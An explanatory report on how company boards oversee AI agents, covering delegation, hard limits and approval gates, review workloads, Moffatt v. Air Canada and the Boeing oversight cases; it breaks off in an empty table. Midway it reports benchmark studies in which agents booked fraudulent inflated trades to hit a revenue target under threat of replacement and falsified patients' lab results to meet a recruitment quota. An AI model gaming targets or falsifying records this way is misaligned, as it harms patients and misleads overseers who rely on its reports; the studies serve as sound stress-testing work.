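# Board oversight of AI agents and the limits built into them

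## What boards do, what AI agents are, and why no one can review every action

Board oversight of AI agents is the part of corporate governance that deals with software acting in a company's name. A company's board is made up of directors, who are legally responsible for the company and appoint and oversee its managers. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending email, making payments or changing data, with little or no human involvement in each step. Companies now let agents buy, trade, write software and deal with customers, faster than any person can review their actions. The directors remain answerable for the result. Whether they can meet that responsibility, and how much limits built into the systems around an agent can help them, depends first on how companies ordinarily delegate authority.

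### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, but they do not run it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's section *Board of directors* requires that a corporation's business "be managed by or under the direction of" its board. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a note in an open law casebook, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives the power to directors rather than shareholders. Shareholders can still dismiss directors in circumstances the statute describes, and some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide.

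The words "or under the direction of" allow directors to appoint a chief executive, who appoints managers, who hire staff, with some authority delegated at each level. Most large companies set this out in a delegation of authority, a set of written rules on who may commit the company to what, and up to what amount. At a hypothetical manufacturer, a buyer might sign orders up to $5,000, a plant manager up to $100,000 and the finance chief up to $2 million, with anything larger going to the board.

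Directors remain responsible for supervising the work they delegate. The English judge Jonathan Parker gave the classic statement of this duty in *In Re Barings Plc* (1998), a case about the fitness of directors of Barings, a London bank that had collapsed in 1995 under one trader's hidden losses. He held that directors may delegate functions to people below them and trust those people to a reasonable extent, but that delegation "does not absolve a director from the duty to supervise". He also held that directors must keep up enough knowledge of the business to do their job, and that no universal rule fixes how much supervision is enough. On that reasoning, a board may delegate work to software but must supervise it to some extent, though nobody has specified how much. The reasoning fits software imperfectly because Parker had human subordinates in mind, whose competence and integrity a director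 can come to trust. Software can have a track record, but it is not obvious what its integrity would be.

Directors also have little time for supervision. Jørgensen and Heide (2026) point out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that boards meet periodically, serve part-time and rely heavily on what management chooses to show them. They expect AI tools to narrow the gap between what directors and managers know, and suspect that courts and investors may then demand more of directors. If this forecast is right, boards could learn more about their companies, but directors would not have more time to read.

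### Software that recommends and software that acts

Most AI in companies has so far worked as a tool. Someone asks for a forecast or a draft, the system produces it, and the person decides what to do with it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, contrast this with agents, which plan and adapt across long sequences of actions and use outside tools, while people check on them only occasionally. Much existing regulation, they argue, assumes that a human user stands between an AI system and its effects, but that assumption fails with agents.

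The language model at the centre of most current AI agents only produces text. Software around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, for example to look up an order, and the software carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the model writes that the job is done. A company can add a check before the software carries out a request.

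Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. Software that only makes recommendations would draft a reply and suggest a $40 refund for an employee to approve. An agent reads the complaint, queries the carrier, pays the $40, emails the customer and closes the file. If the system has matched the complaint to the wrong order, an employee reviewing the recommendation has a chance to notice before the refund is paid, whereas an agent will already have paid it.

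In practice there are many positions between the two. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, describes a range from recommending, through acting within set boundaries while people monitor, to deciding and acting alone. It advises boards to have every agent classified by its autonomy, function, predictability, surroundings and the data it can reach, and reclassified when any of these changes materially. Two of its examples show why autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. An agent told to cut customer waiting times might start cancelling unresolved requests. An agent with permission to book travel may need technical access that would also let it approve expenses or move budgets, which is a risk even if nobody misunderstands anything.

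### Instructions, policies and architectural constraints

A company that wants its agent to get a manager's approval before paying any refund above $200 can put that rule in three different places.

The company can shape the agent itself through training and instructions. The model's developer usually does the training, which shapes the model's general tendencies. The company then adds instructions in plain words, including the sentence about $200. Only this method covers situations that nobody listed in advance, such as how to treat a grieving customer. But an instruction is one piece of text among many that the model processes. The model may misread it, lose track of it during a long task, or follow contrary text that a stranger has planted in an email. Testing can show that the agent usually complies, but not that it always will.

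The company can also write the rule into its policies. A policy binds employees and establishes who should have done what, but it has no effect on an agent until someone turns it into an instruction or software.

Or the company can build an architectural constraint, which is a limit that the systems around an agent enforce whatever the agent decides. Here the payment system checks each refund request from the agent and rejects any above $200 that lacks a manager's approval. Even if a customer persuades the agent to grant a larger refund, the system won't pay it without that approval. But a constraint covers only what its designers thought of. Five refunds of $190 to the same customer will pass unless someone has also capped the total, and the agent may be able to issue store credit through another tool that has no limit. A cap also does not separate a deserved refund of $150 from an undeserved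 one, so the company must rely on the agent's training or a person for that judgment.

Five terms describe most of the devices in use.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | A limit that blocks an action outright | A cash machine pays out nothing beyond the card's daily maximum |
| Soft limit | A warning or instruction that a person or agent can override or ignore | A car chimes when the driver speeds, and keeps going |
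| Approval gate | A point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts | A self-checkout till stops at a bottle of wine until an assistant has checked the customer's age |
| Least privilege | Giving an agent only the access its present task needs | A hotel key card opens one guest room and stops working at checkout |
| Sandbox | A closed computing environment from which an agent can reach only listed files and network addresses | Candidates in an exam hall work from the papers on the desk, without phones |

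A $200 limit is soft if it is written in the agent's instructions and hard if it is built into the payment system. Approval gates differ in the same way. If the payment system holds a refund until a manager consents, the gate is an architectural constraint, whereas an instruction to ask first depends on the agent to follow it.

Evans and colleagues want boards to first agree on "bright lines", things an agent must never do independently, such as making transactions that are irreversible or above a set value. Management then enforces these lines with controls such as time-limited, least-privilege access, testing in a sandbox before launch, and a document setting out which actions need human approval and which people only monitor. (An agent can also work in a sandbox permanently, which protects the company for longer than a test does.) They also want an overriding control that lets someone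 without specialist knowledge stop the agent at once, and they want the company to rehearse using it as it would any other emergency measure.

### Reviewing 40,000 actions a day

Having people check every action would take a large staff. Suppose an online retailer's agents perform 40,000 actions a day, including refunds, supplier orders, address changes and messages. If a reviewer needs two minutes to open the record of an action, understand it and judge it, full review takes 80,000 minutes, or about 1,333 hours, every day. That is about 167 full-time reviewers working eight hours each, not counting cover for holidays.

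Two minutes per action is an assumption, but even at half that time the retailer would need more than 80 reviewers. If it employs ten, each action gets 7.2 seconds, which is enough to glance at an amount but not to check whether the customer's story is plausible. If it checks only 500 actions a day, two people can nearly manage the work, but they cover 1.25% of the total. Such a sample can help the firm estimate how often its agents go wrong, but it won't catch a bad payment outside the sample.

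The directors themselves are even less able to review every action. Ten directors who meet eight times a year for six hours have 480 hours between them. If they dropped all other business and read records separately, at two minutes per action, they would review 14,400 of the year's 14.6 million actions, or about one in a thousand.

Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because timing is also an obstacle. At 40,000 actions a day, the agents act about once every two seconds around the clock. Requiring approval before each action creates a queue, and the company loses the speed for which it bought the agents, but by the time a reviewer checks afterwards, the money is already spent. Reading actions one at a time also reveals little about sequences, since each of five $190 refunds looks unremarkable alone. The review load can also jump because, as Evans and colleagues warn, a company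 can multiply its agents far faster than it could hire staff.

Selective review is feasible, though. If the retailer sends the most consequential 1% of actions to an approval gate, its staff have 400 decisions to make a day. That is a little over 13 hours of work, which two employees can do with care. This works only if the retailer has picked the right 1% and something stops the other 39,600 actions from doing serious damage.

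### The company's liability and the directors' own

If an agent harms a customer or supplier, the company may owe them compensation. Whether any director is personally liable is a separate question.

An early example of company liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same website that excluded applications after travel. Moffatt flew and applied well within the 90 days, but could not get the money. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

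Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the claim, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

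The ruling is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal scholars five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and said it analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada did not file the contract terms on which it relied, so a better-prepared defendant might get further. Rivers also decided the case in negligence, which does not settle whether a company is liable when it took all reasonable care and its system erred anyway. And the chatbot only gave information; it could not have paid the refund itself. Still, an argument that failed over a few sentences on a website seems unlikely to do better over a payment from the company's own account. In Australia, according to Evans and colleagues, organisations will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even where no human gave an explicit instruction. The case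 also shows a limit of constraints on spending, since no cap on payments would have prevented the harm to Moffatt, which came from what the chatbot wrote.

The tribunal made no order against any director of Air Canada. A claim against directors normally rests on the duties they owe to the company, and the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf, must bring it. In Delaware such a claim would often rest on the duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to have a reporting system for serious risks and to act on what it shows. Delaware's statute also protects boards that reasonably rely on experts, according to H2O. An AI agent can therefore cost a company a lot of money while its directors owe nothing. Directors can still face sanctions other than paying compensation. In the Barings case they faced disqualification, a ban on running companies.

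### Surveys of boards in 2026

Surveys suggest that boards have formally accepted responsibility for AI before acquiring the means to exercise it. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. While 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, only 37% said their governance was designed to scale with agents. When IBM asked who answers for an agent's bad outcomes, the most frequent choice, the chief information or technology officer, drew just 17%. Four in five reported that an AI incident had reached the board or top management in the past year, but Nordqvist (2026) cautions in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that these are executives'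 own reports and that no one audited the failures. IBM also sells AI governance software, so it stands to benefit from a gap in governance. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies, and 71% of the 594 who answered a question on skills put AI among the three or fewer that their board most needed to strengthen. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) bases the figure in its title on a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide. PwC, Protiviti and EY all sell advice to companies, but the EY count that Henderson and Smith report in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* comes from company filings instead of opinions. Between January and November 2025, only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed that their directors had received any AI education or training, though some of the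 others may have trained their directors without disclosing it.

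## The proposal that boards set limits instead of supervising decisions

Directors who cannot review AI agents' actions can still set limits on them beforehand. Rohan Sharma urges boards to do this in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article that the World Economic Forum published in April 2026. Sharma, who runs an AI company and has written a book on AI for boards, thinks directors are handing decisions to agents while still governing by methods meant for human judgement. He wants them to give up "the illusion of total control" and build limits into the agents instead. The views are his own, not the Forum's, and he supports them with examples but no data.

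### Three directives and three exercises

Sharma tells boards to require "legible friction", his term for approval gates before high-stakes actions. He accepts that the gates slow decisions down, but he supports them because a company that cannot explain a decision cannot defend it legally. However, a gate does not supply that explanation, since a manager who approves 200 requests a day may sign them all without recording any reasons.

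He also tells boards to "audit the reward, not the route", which means examining the objective an agent pursues and leaving its individual steps alone. In machine learning, a reward function is the score a system is trained to maximise. Most companies don't set it, because they buy agents that run on another firm's model. They do control the agent's written goal and the targets they judge it by, so in practice a board would audit those.

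Sharma's remaining directive is about accountability. He argues that a company keeps the liability for its agents whatever its contracts with vendors say, so a named executive must be accountable for what they do. The executives in IBM's survey did not agree on who that is, so many companies would have to start by choosing someone. Sharma also argues that an agent's act extends the board's own liability, but this conflates the company's liability with its directors', which the law separates. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, for example, but its directors did not.

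Sharma adds three exercises for boards to order at once, including a search for agents that staff have set up without approval. Two surveys suggest that such a search would often find some. In WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026), only 18% of the organisations using or piloting agents said that security staff had inventoried and approved all of them. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 21.1% of organisations cannot account for unsanctioned agent activity. WitnessAI sells AI security software, and the software company AvePoint commissioned the Osterman study, so both companies had a reason to look for gaps.

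Another exercise is a test of directors' and officers' insurance, which pays legal costs and damages when someone sues a company's leaders personally. Sharma thinks most boards are probably underinsured against agents' mistakes, but he offers no figures. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints a clause that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for directors' policies, among others. The clause removes cover for any claim arising from the use of AI, including claims over inadequate AI policies, procedures and training. It would probably exclude a shareholder's suit against directors for failing to oversee an agent.

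It is unclear how common these clauses will become. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) saw more and more insurers asking US state regulators for permission to use three standard AI exclusions. But these apply to general liability policies, which cover matters such as injury and property damage, and nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt them. A policy with no AI clause can also leave a claim uncovered. Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh point out in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* that directors' policies routinely exclude claims connected with professional services, and that this exclusion can apply to a shareholder suit that follows an AI failure. They advise companies to check every liability policy at renewal and to ask insurers to remove AI exclusions. This seems worth doing whether or not Sharma's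 estimate is right.

Sharma calls the last exercise a "synthetic subpoena" drill. Managers must defend one high-stakes decision by an agent as if in court, tracing it to the company's objectives and to what some person intended. He says the system should not be running if they cannot do this.

### A procurement agent that meets its savings target

Sharma's main example is an agent that renegotiates many supply contracts for small gains, ruins a critical supplier and disrupts its own company's supply chain. The agent does what its designers asked. Sharma thinks agents will typically fail like this, by pursuing a badly chosen target very competently, and rarely by breaking down.

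He gives no numbers, so suppose a manufacturer buys a casting from a single foundry for $10, and the foundry spends $9.20 to make it. The manufacturer tells its agent to cut the price by 8%, and the agent negotiates a 2% cut at each quarterly renewal. After four renewals the price is $9.22, just above the $9.20 target. The fifth renewal meets the target by lowering the price to $9.04, but the foundry now loses 16 cents on every casting and eventually closes.

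Most of the usual limits would not prevent this. A spending cap would not be reached, because each contract costs less than the last. Least privilege would not help, because negotiating with the foundry is the agent's job. A sandbox trial would expose the problem only if someone had simulated the foundry's finances. An approval gate for large contracts might hold every renewal for review, but the manager reviewing it would see a 2% saving from a familiar supplier and have good reason to sign.

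Limits work here only if someone wrote them with this danger in mind. For example, the contracting system could refuse any cut that would lower a critical supplier's price by more than 5% over two years. It would block the third cut, leaving the price at $9.60 and the foundry earning 40 cents a casting. An approval gate would also work if it covered every change to a critical supplier's terms and showed the reviewer the earlier cuts. Both need a list of critical suppliers, which is a modest requirement because risk registers commonly list dependence on a sole supplier. Sharma therefore overstates his case when he calls this failure "entirely invisible to a standard risk matrix", though the register might well omit the company's own agent as the cause.

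Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, ran a simulation close to this example. AI agents managed two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, with instructions to maximise their own firm's net income. Of the eight models tested in turn as the manager of one roaster, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most. Its bids for raw beans averaged 15% below the farms' asking prices, against 2% to 9% for the other models, and it paid about $4 a kilogram while they paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues judge its lead to be largely a transfer from the farms. Nobody had told it to push suppliers' prices down. Its score covered only the 90 days, so a farm failing later would not have reduced it.

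The same researchers also tested a bad target. They told both roasters that the board would replace them if they made less than $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, and that no other measure counted. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they traded coffee back and forth at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, they swapped 30 kilograms at about 60 times the market price so each could book $30,000 of revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival roaster, it refused every such offer. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either forbidding fraud or warning of an audit, stopped the inflated trades. This supports Sharma's advice on objectives, because a director could have spotted the problem with the target and one sentence would have fixed it.

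However, written rules often fail under the same kind of pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with rules in the agent's instructions. Depending on the model, agents broke the rules in 0% to 62.8% of runs. One agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial and found only 30, so it overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Its instructions already limited recruitment to patients who qualified, so auditing the instructions would have achieved little. Least privilege would have prevented the falsification by denying the agent permission to edit the records.

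Li and colleagues designed these tasks as a stress test, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. Two of the tasks involved checking experimental data against a statistical threshold, but the models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. It is hard to see how a director could have predicted this difference from the wording of the objectives, which should trouble anyone who hopes to govern by reading them.

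### Conditions set before the agent acts

The "bright lines" that Evans and colleagues want boards to draw are a more modest version of the same idea. Their examples of what an agent must never do alone include irreversible and high-value transactions, decisions with significant legal consequences, and actions affecting vulnerable people. A board can agree on such a list in one meeting, but turning it into hard limits is more difficult. A payment system can check an amount but cannot identify vulnerable customers, so management must find a workable proxy or keep agents away from some customers altogether. The lines would not have saved the foundry either, unless its contracts counted as high-value, because each price cut was reversible and only the closure was not.

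Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue on philosophical grounds that the principal, the person who delegates, must set conditions before the agent starts. If she approves each action, the agent loses the autonomy for which she deployed it. If she watches only for overall patterns, she sees harm after it has built up. Baum and colleagues imagine an academic whose agent handles her correspondence and turns down meetings. Each refusal is sensible by itself, but after a week most of them have fallen on students who wanted supervision, which she would never have accepted. The conditions cover the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations that should guide it where no rule applies, and the events that should make it hand control back. For the procurement agent, one consideration might be that the company needs its suppliers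 to survive, and it might have to hand control back when the total price cut reaches 5%.

Sharma plays down looking back, but Baum and colleagues call it the "engine" of the process: the principal must inspect what the agent did and revise the conditions accordingly. To do this, the principal must be able to express conditions as reasons that allow exceptions, check the agent's record against them, and change them without long delay. Baum and colleagues think that deployed agents do not yet make this possible. They conclude that if high-risk agents cannot be overseen effectively in any other way, companies should defer deploying them until the technology improves. A company can reject that condition if it thinks caps and approval gates are enough for a given task. Deferral also has a drawback wherever the agent would have done better than the present staff.

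Baum and colleagues also hold that the principal owes an explanation for harm within her role even when she did everything right, but deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. That gives Sharma's named executive a clearer job. But the account covers a single person supervising agents and explicitly excludes institutions and groups who share oversight. A board acts for an institution and is itself a group, so the argument isn't settled for boards. Baum and colleagues also concede that written conditions and regular inspections can become empty formalities.

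### Whether fast systems can be audited afterwards

Sharma puts limits ahead of audits because, he writes, systems that work at machine speed "cannot be audited retroactively". He compares a later audit to analysing a bullet's path after it has hit the wall. If he means that the audit comes too late to undo the harm, he is right, but the same goes for audits of people. If he means that it cannot establish what happened, speed is no reason to think so. Software can record each step as fast as an agent takes it, and the record will keep for as long as the auditor needs. Speed does multiply the records, so auditors have to sample them or search them with software. Sharma's own subpoena drill depends on all this, since managers cannot trace a past decision without a usable record. (Even the bullet is an odd choice, as investigators reconstruct trajectories to find out who fired.)

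A narrower claim holds up, which is that prior limits matter most when harm is fast and hard to reverse. This is why brokers in automated markets check limits before each order. Audits can prevent slower harm. Because agents repeat themselves, an audit of this month's actions can prevent next month's harm if the harm builds up more slowly than the reviews come round. The foundry was ruined over five quarterly renewals, and a competent review every six months would have caught the problem. An agent that wires the company's cash to a fraudster, however, does all its damage in the first minute. Whether auditors can tell from a record why an agent acted, as well as what it did, depends on the methods available to them.

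### Approvals that outlast the role they covered

Eva Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 post on the University of Oxford's law blog, points out that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its function changes, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on prior approval. Staff may start using a tool that summarises documents to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks. A tool meant to support decisions can end up making them, because people defer to it and sign off as a formality. The provider may also update the model while the company's paperwork still refers to the original authorisation.

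Erpenbach's cases are illustrations, and she does not say how often such drift occurs. Li and colleagues did measure how rule-breaking changed with model updates, by running the same 40 tasks on older and newer models from nine product families. The rate of rule-breaking rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5 of OpenAI's GPT and from 40% to 62.8% between two versions of xAI's Grok. It fell in five families, but only the GPT and Grok changes were clearly larger than sampling noise. A company that tested its agent before such an update would be relying on results for a different model.

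Her remedy is a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as the one the company approved. She wants boards to treat material model updates, changes of provider and new integrations as possible reasons to reopen an approval. This works only if management hears of the change, so Evans and colleagues suggest that boards ask whether contracts with AI vendors require notice. An architectural constraint survives a model update because it sits outside the model, but it can still go out of date. If a rival closes and an ordinary supplier becomes the only source of some part, the 5% rule will not protect that supplier until someone adds the supplier to the list.

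A minority of the experts whom *MIT Sloan Management Review* polled in 2025 thought existing management methods were sufficient for AI agents. This view has some merit, since managers have long set goals and limits beforehand, left people to do the work and judged the results. Baum and colleagues, who take that pattern of delegation from the management writer Peter Drucker, object that it relies on much that nobody writes down. Employees learn a company's expectations through training and daily contact, and a manager can ask them whether they understand why something matters. An agent has not learned those expectations in this way, and a correction made in conversation may not last. An experienced buyer would probably have known, without any rule, that the manufacturer could not do without its only foundry, although a buyer with a large enough bonus at stake might have pressed the foundry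 too hard anyway.

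## What courts ask of directors: the two Boeing cases

A board that sets limits for its AI agents still has to check whether they work. In Delaware this falls under the duty of oversight, which judges developed without software agents in mind. But two of the leading cases concern Boeing, and the earlier one arose from software that repeatedly pushed planes into a dive. The same judge, Morgan Zurn, let shareholders sue Boeing's directors in 2021 and dismissed another suit against the board in 2026.

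### Two routes to liability

The duty goes back to *In re Caremark* (1996), in which William Allen, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, called a claim of failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed his approach. Zurn (2021) explains in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it. The usual example of the second failure is ignoring a red flag, a warning that reaches directors and signals illegality or serious harm clearly enough to call for action.

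Both routes require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Zurn (2026) stresses in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough. A Delaware company's charter, the document that establishes it, can include a clause freeing directors from damages for carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, and since *Stone* the courts have treated a knowing failure of oversight as disloyalty. Where a company has such a clause, shareholders cannot win damages from directors by proving that they were slow, badly informed or naive about AI agents.

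Shareholders also face an obstacle before trial, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. To take over the claim, shareholders must show in detail that a majority of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. The judge decides this from the complaint and company documents, assuming the shareholders' specific allegations are true. Most oversight claims used to fail at this point.

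*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to get past. In 2015 listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and the company recalled every product, closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its staff, according to Delaware Lawyer (2020). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a shareholder's suit. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that the complaint supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system to monitor" food safety, as Pusey (2019) reports in *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*. The board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell had complied with some food regulations, but this did not show that its directors were monitoring food safety. The court held that boards must be especially rigorous about "mission critical" risks,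 such as food safety for an ice cream maker.

### The 737 MAX and a board without safety reports

Zurn took the facts of the case from the shareholders' complaint and Boeing's own documents, and they were never tested at trial. Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 to compete with a fuel-efficient new Airbus. The aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which made its nose tilt too far up in flight. To correct this, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down.

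Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when the aircraft was both pitched steeply against the airflow and under high acceleration. In 2016 it changed MCAS to act at low speeds on the angle alone. MCAS took that angle from a single external sensor. Birds, lightning or ice could disable this type of sensor, which featured in more than 216 incident reports between 2004 and 2019. Engineers had proposed a feature to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of its cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing's analysts concluded that a malfunction could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, then assumed that pilots would respond within four.

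Boeing's safety assessment also missed that MCAS could activate repeatedly, which in effect gave it unlimited authority over the aircraft. MCAS was not an AI agent, but its design had the same gap as a refund cap that lets five payments of $190 through because it limits each payment and not the total. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down on both flights.

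The board had no regular way of learning about any of this. None of its five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee never mentioned the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. The internal body that handled engineers' safety concerns had no link to the board. One former director said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

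The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors a week after the Lion Air crash. He told them that the fleet was safe, and later blamed the crew. The board's first call about the crash was optional. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, two weeks before the Ethiopian crash, it decided to delay any investigation of its own.

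Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds: that they had no system for monitoring safety, and that they ignored the Lion Air crash, a red flag they learned of from the newspapers. She held that a board cannot rely on reports that managers send when they choose to monitor mission-critical safety. Muilenburg's reports were one-sided at best, and the directors did not press him for more.

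Zurn relied partly on the directors' own words for bad faith. Five days after the Ethiopian crash, director Arthur Collins proposed by email that the board give a whole meeting to quality, and he later recalled that meetings at another company had always opened with product safety. David Calhoun, the lead director, told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash, which was false. Zurn took both as signs that directors knew what they should have been doing. Calhoun's statements are the better evidence, because Collins may have learned from the disaster. Treating Collins's email as an admission could also discourage other directors from writing one like it.

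The shareholders had obtained more than 44,100 Boeing documents before suing, and Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that anything favourable to the directors but missing from those documents did not exist. Directors who discuss an AI agent's failures without keeping a record may later be unable to show that they discussed them.

### The settlement and the missing bolts

According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on a corporate lawyers' site, the parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, one of the largest settlements ever of a suit brought on a company's behalf. Boeing also committed to reforms, including an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, which the directors had already set up in 2019, and a safety organisation reporting to that committee and to the chief engineer. At least three directors had to know about aviation, engineering or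 product safety, and the chief executive could not also be chair.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug flew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, slightly injuring seven passengers and a crew member. To repair defective rivets, Boeing workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. The workers had no experience with door plugs and made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected their work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then accused Boeing of 97 breaches of its rules, and shareholders sued again.

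By then the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders could hardly say that Boeing lacked a reporting system, so they argued that the directors had ignored the information it produced. Ninety-five pages of their complaint were about reports the board and its committees had received over three years.

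### What counts as a red flag

Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), under her test a report is a red flag only if it reaches the directors, signals illegality or imminent serious harm clearly enough that the need to act is evident, and relates closely to the harm that follows. Directors are liable only if they then consciously ignore the red flag.

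The reports failed this test for different reasons:

- **Inexperienced staff and defective supplies.** Zurn classed these as business risks, which directors may weigh as they see fit. A breach of law is different, because directors have no discretion to let the company commit one.
- **Letters and notices from the FAA.** The shareholders said that these concerned missing records of removed parts, the same lapse that preceded the blowout. But the reports mentioned the letters without their subject, and nothing showed that the directors knew it.
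- **Workers wrongly certifying tasks as complete.** Reports described the problem as steady from 2021 to 2023, without "meaningful improvement". They also described management's analysis of the causes, new training and new tools, so Zurn saw a risk that managers were working on.
- **Debris left in aircraft and poor control of tools.** These had no shown connection with the missing bolts.

Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn agreed. She thought the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A practical reason to accept this is that directors would have a motive to request fewer candid reports if shareholders could use every one against them.

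The shareholders also argued that the board had set production targets it knew Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn found no support for this, because Boeing had delayed production increases when defects or regulators required it. She contrasted the case with Massey Energy's, in which the mining company's chief executive had allegedly flouted safety laws to save money.

Under this law, courts judge whether directors acted in good faith, not whether the company's controls worked. Boeing's directors did not have to face trial, even though the company's certification problem had not improved in two years and an aircraft had lost part of its side.

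Other judges may be stricter. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick accepted that several weaker warnings could together amount to a red flag. The bank's board had responded to the warnings, but it took a year and a half to end the illegal practice, allegedly so it could first plan how to replace the revenue. A board that learned its AI agents were charging unlawful fees would be in a similar position if it kept collecting the fees while managers looked for other income.

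### The Blue Bell trial

Both Boeing rulings decided only whether a suit could go ahead. The Blue Bell case went further, and in February 2026 it became the first oversight case to reach trial in the Court of Chancery. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reports that the case continued after a related suit settled for $60 million in 2020.

Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that monthly board meetings produced detailed minutes (Kay, 2026, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*). But on the third day, the vice president of operations said that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sold the products (Kay, 2026, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected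 Testing*).

The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) considered the directors very likely to win, although their testimony had raised doubts in the court about how warnings reached them. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. A ruling against the directors would be the first based on trial testimony to show what a knowing failure of oversight looks like.

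### Reports about AI agents

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026. The Boeing rulings still allow some predictions. Suppose the directors of the online retailer whose agents perform 40,000 actions a day received the following reports.

| Report to the directors | Red flag under the 2026 test? | Reason |
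|---|---|---|
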